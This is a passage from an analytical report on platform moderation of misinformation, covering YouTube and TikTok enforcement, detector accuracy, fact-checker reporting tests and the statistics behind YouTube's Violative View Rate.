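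Smitha Milli and colleagues took the first approach in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They asked Twitter users to rate posts from their own feeds and compared the platform's engagement-based ranking with a chronological one. The engagement ranking showed more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. When the researchers reordered posts by users' stated preferences, the anger and hostility declined, but the new order may also have favoured posts that agreed with the user's politics. A video feed ranked by stated preference could similarly reinforce misinformation, because people who believe a false claim may sincerely ask for more of it.

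In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues report an experiment in which 1,256 volunteers used a browser extension that reordered their X feeds for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved them down the feed for some people and up for others. Moving the posts down made people feel warmer toward the opposing party, and moving them up made people feel colder, by about two points on a 100-point scale in each case.

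This shows that outsiders can re-rank a live feed without the platform's help and a language model can make the judgements fast enough. But hostility is easier to recognise from a post's wording than falsehood is, so a similar tool for YouTube would have to check the claims in a video's transcript. A browser extension also can't alter the feed in a phone app, where most people watch.

Ranking could also reward agreement between groups that usually disagree, which is how the systems for viewer-written notes select their notes. It would then favour a video that both left-wing and right-wing viewers found informative. But this measures broad approval, not accuracy, so it might rank a false cancer cure with no political content above a correct report on election fraud that one side dislikes.

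### Who judges, and what mistakes cost

Every version of credibility ranking needs somebody to decide what is credible. Buntain and colleagues worry about leaving this to YouTube, which could in principle demote legitimate videos that threaten its business, such as those calling for tighter regulation of social media. They found no evidence that it had, but outsiders can't rule it out because YouTube does not identify the videos it demotes. Giving the decision to a government raises the fear that ministers will favour outlets that treat them kindly.

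A ranking based on engagement already favours some creators over others, so leaving credibility out does not make it neutral. That answers the claim that platforms shouldn't interfere at all, but not who should have the power to interfere. YouTube partly solves this by using outside evaluators and public guidelines, which separates the people who judge videos from those who profit from them. This solution would be more convincing if researchers could check the judgements on a sample of demoted videos.

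Mistakes are a problem even with honest judges, because misleading videos are a small minority. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of every 100,000 videos deserve demotion, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will correctly demote 450 videos and wrongly demote 995. More than two-thirds of the demoted videos will not have deserved it, although the classifier is right about 99% of the time. The same difficulty arises whenever a system searches for something rare. A platform can reduce these errors by demoting only when the classifier is very confident, which lets more misleading videos through, or by having people check the flagged videos, which costs money.

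Small creators have the most to lose when a platform ranks videos by credibility. A new channel depends on recommendations to be seen and has no record from which a platform could infer that it is reliable, whereas a large broadcaster has subscribers, a name that people search for and probably a contact at YouTube. If YouTube judges videos largely by their channel, as Faddoul and colleagues' results suggest, one bad judgment could affect everything the creator makes.

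Creators may never learn that a platform has demoted their videos. In 2020, Buntain and colleagues noted that YouTube gave creators no way to find out, and therefore no chance to appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act has since required platforms to explain a demotion to the person who posted the content if they consider the content illegal or against their terms. Borderline content by definition breaks no rule, so it is unclear how much the Act protects creators who post it.

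Mild demotion makes such errors less harmful. In the example, a multiplier of 0.8 moved B from first place to second. If B had been accurate and the classifier had misread it, its creator would have lost some views but not the whole audience. Platforms could reserve ineligibility for cases that a person has checked and use a discount for the rest.

The last objection is that people will watch less. Demoting borderline content should reduce viewing only slightly, since YouTube says such videos make up a tiny share of it. Raising authoritative sources affects far more of the site and could reduce viewing more, particularly if it put news in front of people who had come for something else. YouTube reported in 2019 that viewing of its authoritative news partners had grown by 60% that year, but did not report what happened to the videos they displaced. A randomised trial could measure the net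 effect on viewing within weeks, and YouTube routinely runs such trials on its ranking.

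## Finding, reporting and sanctioning violative videos

A platform can demote a borderline video based on a score, without telling anyone. Acting against a violative video takes more steps. The platform has to find the video, decide which published rule it breaks and choose a penalty, and the creator can then appeal.

### From upload to penalty

YouTube finds suspect videos through automated systems, reports from viewers and reports from members of its Priority Flagger programme. These members are non-profit organisations and government agencies that have proved good at spotting violations. Reviewers check a flagged video against all of YouTube's rules, whatever it was flagged for. They can remove it, restrict it (for example, to adults) or leave it alone.

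Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* reports that YouTube removed 9.46 million individual videos in one quarter, for which figures were available by March 2025. Automated systems were the first to flag 96.5% of them, viewers 2.8% and organisations 0.7%. Government agencies were the first to flag one video. These percentages cover only videos that YouTube removed. They exclude, for example, a false medical claim that no classifier recognises and no viewer reports, so they don't show how much each method misses.

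Misinformation accounted for 62,272 of the removed videos (0.7%), compared with 54% for child safety. YouTube's rules against false content are narrow, so a low figure is expected, and it does not measure how many false videos remain.

YouTube also terminates channels, removing all their videos, if they get three strikes in 90 days, commit one severe abuse or exist only to break the rules. In the same quarter, it terminated 4.8 million channels, which removed another 54.2 million videos, nearly six times as many as it removed individually. Spam and scams accounted for 87% of the terminations and misinformation for 2.9%. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* explains that the misinformation category for channels then included impersonation and some other deceptive practices, so the 2.9% was not limited to channels that made false claims.

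Demonetisation is a separate process with its own rules about which videos are suitable for advertising. A video can lose its advertising but stay online without a strike. On TikTok, the milder penalty is to make a video ineligible for the For You feed.

In October 2026, YouTube was testing a second chance for some channels facing termination over spam. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* that their owners get 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos, or can delete everything and keep their subscribers and monetisation status. YouTube has been harsher on mass-produced AI videos. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that it had terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them and was testing viewer surveys to identify such videos. Creators who never appear on camera complained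 that the crackdown was affecting them too.

A creator who thinks YouTube has made a mistake can appeal. After correcting a bug in its records, Google reported that YouTube reinstated 26,483 videos between July and September 2023.

### Where views accumulate

Violative videos collect views whenever they are online and waiting for someone to act.

| Stage | What can happen to views |
|---|---|
| Automated scoring | The system can catch a video before anyone watches it |
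| Report by a viewer or organisation | Somebody has to come across the video first, by which time others may have watched it |
| Human review | Views continue while the video waits, unless the platform keeps it out of recommendations |
| Appeal | A wrongly removed video loses views while its creator waits |

In the quarter that Google reported, 55% of the removed videos had no views, another 25% had between one and ten, and only 1.27% had more than 10,000. But the 1.27% had far more views in total than the 80% with ten or fewer. They amounted to about 120,000 videos and must have had at least 1.2 billion views, while the 80% had at most 24 million.

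YouTube used to remove a larger share before anyone watched, between 73% and 81% in every quarter from late 2017 to mid-2019. The drop since then doesn't prove that YouTube has become slower, because it may now remove different kinds of video.

Delay matters even more when a false story is about a specific event. AI Forensics' *Truth be Dammed* (2025), a joint study with the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es, looked at videos posted in the month after the October 2024 floods in Valencia. Misleading videos about the climate and the floods gained at least 13 million views on YouTube and 8.3 million on TikTok, and many were still available a year later. Some may not have broken a rule, but removing a video after a year would have achieved little.

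### Which video to review first

Reviewers can't watch everything at once, so the order of the queue determines which violations they catch in time. Suppose a reviewer has time for two of these four videos. The numbers are invented.

| Video | Chance of a violation | Expected further views | Expected violative views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a known hoax on a new channel | 95% | 20 | 19 |
| Doctored interview on a small channel | 80% | 200 | 160 |
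| Popular commentator on vaccines | 30% | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| New song by a famous singer | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Ordering the queue by probability of violation puts the hoax and the interview first, so the reviewer can expect to find 1.75 violations but prevent only 179 violative views. Ordering it by expected views puts the song and the commentator first, for an expected 0.3 violations found and 30,100 violative views prevented. Ordering it by the last column puts the commentator and the interview first, for an expected 1.1 violations found and 30,160 violative views prevented.

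The first order suits a company that wants to report many removals, while the third suits one that wants a low Violative View Rate, YouTube's estimate of the share of all views that go to violative videos. The third order also gives reviewers more doubtful cases, and they will usually leave up a video with a 30% chance of being violative. It also requires a forecast of future views, because removing a video prevents only the views it has not yet had. A video that has already had a million views may get few more, while a new upload with 50 views may be about to get many.

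Even the best way of prioritizing videos by views neglects those with small audiences. A video that persuades 200 cancer patients to stop treatment could do more harm than a silly hoax with a million viewers, so a platform would also need to weigh how serious each violation is.

### How multimodal detectors work

The automated part of the process has a large research literature. A multimodal detector uses more than one kind of information from a video. Li and colleagues surveyed papers published between 2014 and 2024 and found that most of the leading models have three stages.

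1. Encoding turns each kind of information into a list of numbers. One network might process the title and transcript, another the soundtrack and a third the images.
2. Fusion combines the lists, so that the model can use relationships between them.
3. Classification turns the combined list into a verdict, such as "misleading" or "not misleading".

Fusion, which analyzes parts of a video such as its images and caption together, is useful because a video can mislead even when each part looks normal. For example, genuine footage of an old flood might have a caption about yesterday's heavy rain. A detector might find that the season in the footage doesn't match the date in the caption, but if nothing in the video shows when it was filmed, the detector would have to search for earlier copies.

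Some models also measure the emotional tone of the comments or soundtrack, or identify the video's topic before judging it. Li and colleagues list scores for 12 models, all of which use text and moving images. Eight also use sound.

Detectors have particular trouble with satire because irony is hard to recognise. A model trained on one type of misleading video may also do poorly on another. It can be hard to tell why a model flagged a video, which is a problem when a platform has to explain a removal to a creator, or when a reviewer needs to know which ten seconds of a two-hour podcast to check.

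### Why high scores can mislead

The 12 models' best F1 scores range from 0.79 to 0.95. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged videos that really are misleading, and recall is the share of misleading videos that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. F1 is low if either measure is low, so a detector can't get a good score by flagging everything.

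The score of 0.95 comes from a test on only 150 videos. Li and colleagues list a gain beside each score, apparently over the best earlier model. The gain for this one is 0.002, and changing the verdict on a single video would move the score by more than that. The models also used different datasets, so the 0.95 model isn't necessarily better than one that scored 0.81 on harder videos.

A bigger problem is that misleading videos usually make up a much larger share of test sets than of platforms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of misleading videos and wrongly flags 5% of the others in both settings.

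| Videos checked | Misleading | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, half misleading | 100 | 95 | 5 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 10,000, 10% misleading | 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% | 0.79 |
| 10,000, 1% misleading | 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% | 0.28 |

Every row uses the same detector. In the last row, five out of six flagged videos break no rules. The demotion classifier in the earlier example similarly made more wrong demotions than right ones.

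The detector may perform even worse in actual use. The table's figures hold only if its error rates stay the same outside the test, but new events bring claims and footage that were not in its training data, and people who want to avoid detection will change what they post. Many of the datasets are small or cover a single country's platforms, and some of their videos have since gone offline, which makes it hard to test new models on them.

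A platform can tolerate low precision if the detector only selects videos for human review. In the last row, reviewers would have to watch 590 videos instead of 10,000 and would find 95 of the 100 misleading ones. Automatic removal would be much harder to justify, because it would also take down the other 495 videos. The survey's scores are for models developed by 2024. Newer language models may well make fewer mistakes, but their precision will also be lower when misleading videos are rare.

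### YouCred and the fact-checkers

Unlike YouTube's reviewers, fact-checkers outside the platforms know which claims are false but cannot directly see what people are uploading. Juneja (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Defending Against Algorithmically Curated Misinformation*, interviewed 14 fact-checking organisations and news agencies on four continents about their work. One theme was scepticism about AI and automation, alongside a need for better tools.

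She then developed YouCred with PesaCheck, Africa's largest indigenous fact-checking organisation. A fact-checker can start by giving YouCred a few videos on a subject. The system generates search queries about the subject, and the fact-checker filters the results and opens the videos that look suspicious. The fact-checker uses an annotation page to record a judgement about each video, and databases store the annotations and claims for later. Fact-checkers still decide what is false, and the software mainly saves them from having to think of every phrase a rumour might appear under.

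For nine months, Juneja tracked how PesaCheck's staff used YouCred and interviewed them. She concluded that they found it useful in practice. This is better evidence than a short laboratory test, although she was evaluating her own system with the organisation that had helped to design it. She evaluated whether fact-checkers accepted the tool, so her results can't show how many misleading videos they would have found without it.

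YouCred helps find rule-breaking videos, but fact-checkers can't remove a video or stop its advertising. They have to report it and hope that the platform acts.

### Reporting climate videos in October 2026

The fact-checking organisations Science Feedback and Maldita.es jointly tested what happens after such reports, using French and Spanish videos. Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation*, published on 13 October 2026, describes the investigation.

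The researchers searched both platforms for terms they often see in misleading climate videos. An AI model picked out results that probably broke the platforms' rules. Fact-checkers then reviewed the most-viewed of these and reported the ones they confirmed. In a second round, they looked for more videos from accounts they already knew to be repeat offenders.

| | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
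| Videos the AI model flagged | 331 | 894 |
| Confirmed and reported, first round | 87 | 82 |
| Reported from repeat offenders | 87 | 81 |
| Total reported | 174 | 163 |
| Action on French videos, first round | 3% restricted | 5% with signs of demonetisation |
| Action on Spanish videos, first round | 17% restricted | 4% with signs of demonetisation |

The percentages come from *Klimafakes auf YouTube und TikTok* (Wannenmacher, 2026), an article for the fact-checking site Mimikama. The number of confirmed videos doesn't measure the AI model's precision, because the fact-checkers didn't review everything it had flagged.

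TikTok prohibits misinformation that denies climate change, misrepresents its causes or contradicts its established environmental impact, so the researchers reported videos there as harmful misinformation. YouTube allows such videos, but since 2021 it has barred advertising on those that contradict the scientific consensus on the existence and causes of climate change. The researchers therefore reported only YouTube videos that carried advertising or otherwise earned money.

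YouTube did not respond to any of the reports. After 72 hours, fewer than 5% of the videos showed signs of demonetisation, or about four videos in the first round. Some of the others had an information panel linking to the United Nations or Wikipedia but were still earning money. YouTube's reporting page lists only removal and age restriction as possible outcomes, so a person who reports a video under the advertising rule has no way to learn whether the report worked.

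TikTok restricted more of the Spanish videos than the French ones, but only a small minority overall. In the cases that Science Feedback traced, TikTok had applied its rule on conspiracy theories, which leads to demotion, rather than its rule on climate misinformation. It also left up videos about chemtrails and geoengineering that made almost the same claims as videos it had restricted. This inconsistency is harder to excuse than the small number of restrictions. TikTok might reasonably disagree with the fact-checkers about how harmful a claim is, but it should treat videos that make the same claim alike.

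The researchers made 147 appeals to TikTok, which changed none of its decisions. The organisations suspect that TikTok automated much of the process. Wannenmacher objects that the unchanged decisions don't prove this, because a human reviewer who read the rule as TikTok first did would have reached the same result. An error in the displayed dates also made it difficult to tell how long TikTok took to respond.

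Accounts with several reported videos faced no visible consequences on either platform. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, people can take disputes to certified bodies outside the platforms, and Maldita.es did so in Spain. After a month, the body it used had answered about 10% of the complaints.

TikTok says it either removes harmful climate misinformation or keeps it out of the For You feed, works with independent fact-checkers, and lets people follow their reports in the app. The investigation doesn't contradict the last two claims, but it suggests that outside reports seldom lead to action.

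Its results apply to popular videos in two languages that professional fact-checkers judged to be violations. They do not show how much climate misinformation there is on either platform, or how often the platforms act before anyone complains. The sample excluded videos that YouTube had already demonetised or TikTok had already removed, so it contained only cases the platforms had missed. The researchers had no access to payment records, so they inferred demonetisation from missing advertisements and outside tools. Seventy-two hours is also short for a careful review. The lack of any reply is the firmest finding because it doesn't depend on any of these choices.

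### Earlier tests of the advertising rule

Science Feedback first checked YouTube's rule in December 2021, weeks after it took effect. Of 36 videos that its reviewers found misleading, 20 fell under the rule, and ten of these were still making money, eight through advertisements and two through merchandise. This result can't be compared directly with the figure of under 5% in 2026, because the earlier test counted how many videos were making money at one moment, while the later one started with videos that were all making money and checked whether that changed.

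In March, Maldita.es' *YouTube Lies* (2026) described a smaller test of 20 channels with 21 million subscribers in total. Half of the channels were among the 50 most-subscribed news and politics channels in Spain. Maldita.es reported a misleading video from each channel to YouTube on 30 January. More than a month later, YouTube hadn't replied and all the videos were still earning money. On a larger scale, SIMODS similarly found advertising on most of the eligible low-credibility channels it checked.

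Maldita.es argues that YouTube's silence breaches the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to give people who complain a reasoned decision "without undue delay". It also points out that many of the videos carried a climate information panel, so YouTube's systems had recognised the subject. But the panels also appear beside accurate videos, and YouTube would still face the harder task of working out which videos deny the consensus.

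YouTube's rule may also not have covered some of the videos. One claimed that there is no statistical evidence that warming makes hurricanes, floods or droughts worse. That claim concerns the effects of climate change, while the rule covers its existence and causes. In the 2021 test, 16 of the 36 misleading videos also fell outside the definition.

Creators can exploit this gap. The Star's *YouTube making money off new breed of climate denial, monitoring group says* (2024) describes a study in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to review the transcripts of 12,058 videos from 96 channels. The group found that creators had turned to new arguments that YouTube's policy did not cover. Rules against particular false claims tend to go out of date in this way, but broader rules leave more to the judgement of whoever applies them.

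The reliance on advertising rules is part of a wider pattern. In *All talk, no rules*, Kuznetsova (2026) analysed 95 documents from Meta, YouTube, TikTok and X and found that the companies preferred labels, demotion and demonetisation to removal for climate misinformation. She calls the gap between their public commitments and their rules "governance-washing". The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2025), which is linked to Germany's Green Party, compared six platforms and found that only TikTok had a content policy specifically on climate. The October investigation suggests that TikTok's policy made less difference than might be expected.

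### Public-interest exceptions

YouTube was loosening its moderation rules while fact-checkers were asking it to enforce them more strictly. In mid-December 2024, it gave its moderators new training material, which the *New York Times* later obtained. The Star carried the *Times* report as *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025).

YouTube had long made exceptions for videos with educational, documentary, scientific or artistic value. The new guidance widened the exception for videos in the public interest, which included discussion of elections, race, gender, abortion, immigration and censorship. From 18 December, YouTube removed such a video only if half or more of it broke the rules, whereas the limit had been a quarter. Moderators who had doubts were to take the video to a superior instead of removing it.

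One training example was a video that falsely claimed that COVID-19 vaccines alter people's genes. YouTube's staff agreed that it broke the medical misinformation policy but left it up because it covered recent decisions by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary, and did not explicitly tell viewers to refuse vaccination. The staff also took news headlines about side effects as a sign that the subject was "highly debated". The video later disappeared from YouTube for unclear reasons.

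Leaving up a video about what a health secretary is doing is defensible, since voters need to be able to discuss it. During the pandemic, YouTube removed recordings of local council meetings, and a discussion between Florida's governor and a panel of scientists, as medical misinformation. People who wanted to know or criticise what their officials had said lost a record of it. YouTube spokesperson Nicole Bell said the company updates its exceptions as public discussion changes and still aims to prevent egregious harm.

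Using public debate as a test gives a false claim more protection as it becomes more prominent. A vaccine rumour that only a few people repeat could be removed, while the same rumour from a cabinet minister could stay up, although it will probably reach and persuade far more people. The time limit is also crude, because a twenty-second false claim can do harm in a video of any length, and a creator can reduce the claim's share of the video by talking about something else for longer.

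Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the newspaper that companies loosen moderation for profit, because they spend less on reviewing videos and keep more material for people to watch. YouTube removed 192,586 videos for hateful or abusive content in the first quarter of 2025, 22% more than a year earlier, which does not suggest that it had stopped enforcing its hate speech rules. But removals could rise even under weaker rules if people uploaded more videos, and the figure doesn't cover misinformation.

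The guidance remained internal for about a year. Naidu's *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (2025) reports that in December 2025 YouTube added public-interest content to the exceptions in several of its published rules, including those on misinformation. This made the exception visible to creators and fact-checkers.

### The return of banned creators

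On 23 September 2025, lawyers for Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, told the House Judiciary Committee in a letter that YouTube would let some banned creators return. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* reports that the offer covered all creators whose channels YouTube had terminated for repeatedly violating COVID-19 and election rules that were no longer in effect. In 2023, YouTube had stopped removing false claims of fraud in past American presidential elections, and in 2024 it had retired its separate COVID-19 rules. The lawyers also promised that YouTube "will not empower third-party fact-checkers" to moderate content, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube will reinstate accounts banned for Biden-era misinformation violations*.

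The programme that YouTube launched in October 2025 is broader than this, because it is open to creators banned for many kinds of violation, but also narrower, because YouTube decides case by case, taking into account how severe or persistent the violations were. Creators must wait a year after termination before applying. Those who were banned for copyright infringement or who broke YouTube's rules on creators' conduct can't apply. A successful applicant gets a new channel without the old subscribers, and can apply for advertising income again after reaching the usual thresholds. In August 2026, YouTube's help page still described the programme as a gradual pilot.

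The free-expression argument is strongest for people banned under rules that YouTube has since abandoned. A lifetime ban is a heavy penalty for a video that would be allowed today, especially as official advice and scientific knowledge changed during the pandemic. Appeals offer limited help because creators have only one year to file one. *YouTube's Second Chance program is sadly the result of more jawboning*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, adds that viewers and advertisers can leave if they dislike the result. The institute objects that the program came about through "jawboning", or informal government pressure on private companies, and wants users to decide what platforms allow.

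Alphabet's letter blamed earlier pressure from the Biden administration, whose senior officials it said had "conducted repeated and sustained outreach" about pandemic videos that did not break YouTube's rules. Jamie Raskin, the committee's leading Democrat, replied in a letter that 20 Alphabet employees had testified and none had described coercion (Raskin, 2025). A senior employee in YouTube's safety division did not recall any pressure from the administration behind a 2021 change to the vaccine policy. YouTube had begun removing pandemic misinformation in February 2020, under President Trump, and had taken down roughly 200,000 videos by that October.

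The two accounts conflict less than the letters suggest. Officials can press a company repeatedly without forcing it to do anything, and several of the employees said only that they did not recall coercion. Still, sworn or legally binding testimony deserves more weight than an unsworn letter from lawyers. The early removals also show that YouTube was willing to act without being told to by the Biden administration.

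Raskin suspects that the real pressure came from the Trump administration. Days after the letter, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that YouTube changed its moderation policy in exchange for anything. The dispute over motives also doesn't settle whether the bans were too harsh, because YouTube could have made a sensible change for a bad reason.

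One of the programme's intended beneficiaries, a conservative creator, dismissed it as "lip service" in Washington Examiner's *Conservative content creators doubt YouTube's free speech turnaround*, but she gave YouTube credit for restoring the old channel of Sneako, a commentator it had banned for three years under its COVID-19 rules. State AG Report's *Republican AGs Press Alphabet on YouTube Moderation Practices* reports that sixteen Republican attorneys general have since complained to Alphabet that the discontinued rules were still affecting some creators.

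Returning creators may re-upload old videos that comply with the current rules. A video claiming that fraud decided the 2020 election can therefore return. A video against COVID-19 vaccines, however, still has to comply with the general medical misinformation policy or qualify for the public-interest exception.

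## Measuring how many views go to violative videos

YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos for breaking its rules in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*. That total doesn't show how often people had watched them. If the total doubled, YouTube might have become better at finding violative videos, or people might have uploaded twice as many.

Percentages based on removals have a similar weakness. YouTube wrote in its 2021 announcement *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* that automated flagging detected 94% of all violative content, but such figures cover only the videos it removed. A platform that found only ten of 1,000 violative videos, nine of them by software, could report an automated detection rate of 90%.

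The speed of removal is also a poor guide to how many views a video gets. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), which European Union law required, gives the example of two videos that both count as fast removals because YouTube takes them down within 24 hours, although one has 100 views by then and the other has a million.

The Violative View Rate (VVR) measures views instead:

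VVR = views of violative videos / all views

The violative view rate (VVR) weights videos by views, so a video with a million views counts 10,000 times as much as one with 100. The journalist Daisuke Wakabayashi reported in 2021 that a view counts even if the viewer stops before the part that breaks the rules, so VVR somewhat overstates how much violative material people see. It also doesn't measure severity, so a view of a video with dangerous medical advice counts the same as a view of one with a minor violation.

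### How YouTube samples views

Reviewers can't judge every video, so YouTube estimates VVR from a sample. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes the procedure in detail. Arnold Barnett is a professor of statistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Google commissioned and paid for his assessment.

1. A machine-learning classifier gives each video a risk score from 0 to 1. A higher score means that a violation is more likely, but the score is not itself a probability.
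2. YouTube sorts views into five groups, called strata. Four cover different ranges of scores, and the fifth is for videos without a score, such as those uploaded very recently.
3. Each day, YouTube draws a random sample of views from every stratum. A widely watched video is therefore more likely to enter the sample.
4. Trained reviewers decide whether each sampled video breaks the rules.
5. YouTube multiplies the violation rate in each stratum by that stratum's share of all views, then adds up the results.

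The riskier strata make up a larger share of the sample than of views, and the weighting in the last step corrects for this. YouTube adjusts the sample sizes daily, using the violation rates of the previous 90 days. Barnett suggested considering 30 days instead, because a long average is slow to reflect a sudden change.

A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate can still be right on average. The classifier may give a low score to a false medical claim in a calm lecture, but reviewers also check views from the lowest-risk stratum, so they can still find it. Reviewers' mistakes are more serious because they directly change the result.

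### How precise the estimate is

Barnett tested the method on an invented population of views that resembled YouTube's and had a true VVR of 0.2%. He sampled 4,000 views a day, in line with YouTube's practice.

| Stratum | Share of all views | Violative views in stratum | Views sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 |
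| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

A simple random sample of 4,000 views would contain eight violative ones on average, but chance could easily produce four or 12. The standard deviation, which measures this variation, depends on the true rate (p) and the number of views sampled (n):

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.002 × 0.998 / 4,000) ≈ 0.071 percentage points

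With strata, the formula adds up the uncertainty from each one. W is the stratum's share of all views, and p and n are its own violation rate and sample size:

standard deviation = √(sum of W²p(1 − p) / n) ≈ 0.054 percentage points

A simple random sample would need about 6,900 views to be as precise. The sample sizes in the table are proportional to W√(p(1 − p)), a standard rule for minimizing the standard deviation. This allocation also gives YouTube about 24 violations a day to learn from instead of eight. When Barnett split the scored videos into eight strata instead of four, the standard deviation fell only to 0.052.

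One day's figure is still too imprecise to be of much use. Its 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard deviation, or about 0.11 points, so a true rate of 0.2% would typically produce estimates between 0.09% and 0.31%. The quarterly figure averages about 91 days, which greatly reduces the margin:

margin of error = 1.96 × 0.054 / √91 ≈ 0.011 percentage points

This agrees well with the margin of 0.010 points that YouTube published for late 2020 and early 2021.

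Averaging over a quarter also hides short bursts. If VVR doubled from 0.2% to 0.4% for two days, the quarterly figure would rise by only about 0.004 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Violative videos about a riot or an election in one country could therefore reach many people there without visibly changing the worldwide figure.

### What Barnett did not examine

Barnett called the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", and Google quotes this verdict in its risk assessment. The verdict applies to the sampling design, and Barnett did not evaluate the details of the classifier or the quality of the reviews. He relied on documents and conversations with staff, without access to YouTube's underlying data or the code that selects the samples and calculates VVR. His assessment is good evidence that the method can work, but he did not check the published numbers.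 His conclusion gives the VVR as about 0.01%, apparently by mistake, since his own table gives 0.18%.

The quality of the reviews matters a lot because violations are so rare. Suppose the true VVR is 0.1% and reviewers miss 30% of violations. The estimate will be 0.07%, however many views YouTube samples. If the same reviewers also wrongly reject one in 2,000 acceptable views, the estimate rises by 0.05 points to 0.12%. The published margin of error covers only random sampling error, so it would not account for either kind of mistake.

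YouTube's reviewers can consult senior colleagues and language experts, and the company waits 14 days after a quarter ends so that it can correct errors. Barnett thought these measures made frequent mistakes unlikely. But misinformation is probably harder to judge than most violations, because a reviewer has to know whether a claim is false as well as what the rule says. Even the professional fact-checkers in the SIMODS project sometimes disagreed with one another.

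### VVR since 2017

Google publishes a 95% interval for each quarter. These are some of the figures:

| Quarter | VVR |
|---|---|
| October–December 2017 | 0.63–0.72% |
| October–December 2018 | 0.23–0.27% |
| October–December 2020 | 0.16–0.18% |
| April–June 2021 | 0.19–0.21% |
| July–September 2021 | 0.09–0.11% |
| October–December 2023 | 0.11–0.12% |
| October–December 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |

YouTube attributes the fall between 2017 and 2020 largely to its investment in machine learning. The later halving, between the second and third quarters of 2021, is far too large to be sampling error. Either people watched far fewer violative videos that summer or YouTube changed how it measured them. Google says it keeps improving the method behind VVR, but its log of reporting changes has no entry that would explain the drop.

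In its risk assessment for the year to June 2025, Google put VVR at around 0.1%, which would be ten million of every ten billion views. YouTube told Wakabayashi in 2021 that it would not disclose the total number of views of violative videos, saying that a percentage gave a better sense of their place on the platform. Readers need both numbers, because VVR could fall while total violative views rose if people watched more videos.

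An average can also hide very unequal exposure. A VVR of 0.1% could mean that one in every 1,000 of each viewer's views is violative, or that 1% of viewers get violative videos in one of every ten views and the rest get none. Viewing of extremist channels was heavily concentrated among a small share of people in Chen, Nyhan and colleagues' browsing data, so violative viewing may be too. The published series doesn't show whether it is, or break the rate down by country, language or type of violation.

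### How changes in the rules affect VVR

VVR depends on what YouTube prohibits. In March 2025, YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling, which Google says caused a slight increase in VVR. This could happen without viewers watching more gambling, because the new rules made some videos they already watched violative. YouTube's *Singapore Code of Practice for Online Safety Transparency Report* (2025) adds that YouTube began restricting some other videos about online casinos to adults. Those videos comply with the rules, so they should not count towards VVR.

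Looser rules should have the opposite effect. Suppose that 12 million of ten billion views go to violative videos, which makes VVR 0.12%. If YouTube then exempts videos that account for four million of those 12 million views, VVR falls to 0.08%, even though people are watching the same videos. Views of the newly permitted videos may even rise, because YouTube no longer removes them. Wakabayashi pointed out in 2021 that VVR could also fall if reviewers judged fewer videos to be violative.

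YouTube has loosened several rules since then, including those on COVID-19 and past American elections, and Tech Policy Press describes a wider retreat from misinformation rules among platforms. But the published figures show no obvious effect. VVR rose slightly in the second half of 2023, the year YouTube changed its election rules. The broader public-interest exception began in December 2024, too late to explain most of that quarter's fall in VVR to 0.08–0.09%.

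One likely reason is that misinformation is a tiny part of what YouTube removes. Its share of violative views could be higher than its share of removals, but even a large change in misinformation might not noticeably change the total. YouTube could settle the question by having reviewers judge one quarter's sample under both the old and new rules, then publishing both results by type of violation.

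VVR also depends on how a view is defined. YouTube was due to change how it counts public views on 24 August 2026 (Combs, 2026, *YouTube to change how it counts video views*). The new method treats all video formats alike and would probably raise the totals (Washenko, 2026, *YouTube public view counts will likely get higher starting next week*). If YouTube applied it to VVR too, the rate could change without any change in viewing. It may make no difference, though, because Barnett's 2021 description already counted a view of any length.

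### Why 0.1% and 12% can both be right

SIMODS estimated that 12.3% of relevant, widely seen posts on YouTube were misleading in October 2025, more than 100 times the VVR. The two figures measure different things. The VVR is a share of all views worldwide, including those of music and football videos, while SIMODS covered only five contentious subjects in four countries. SIMODS also counted misleading posts whether or not they broke YouTube's rules.

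The example below takes the 12.3% and a VVR of 0.1% from the real estimates. The other proportions are invented.

| Group of views | Number | Share of all views |
|---|---|---|
| All views | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Views of relevant posts on the five subjects | 20,000 | 2% |
| Misleading (12.3% of the relevant views) | 2,460 | 0.25% |
| Misleading and violative | 246 | 0.02% |
| Violative for other reasons | 754 | 0.08% |
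| All violative views | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Here, misleading videos get almost two and a half times as many views as all violative videos, and nine-tenths of the views on misleading videos don't count towards VVR. The real ratio could be higher or lower, because YouTube doesn't publish the share of its views that go to these subjects.

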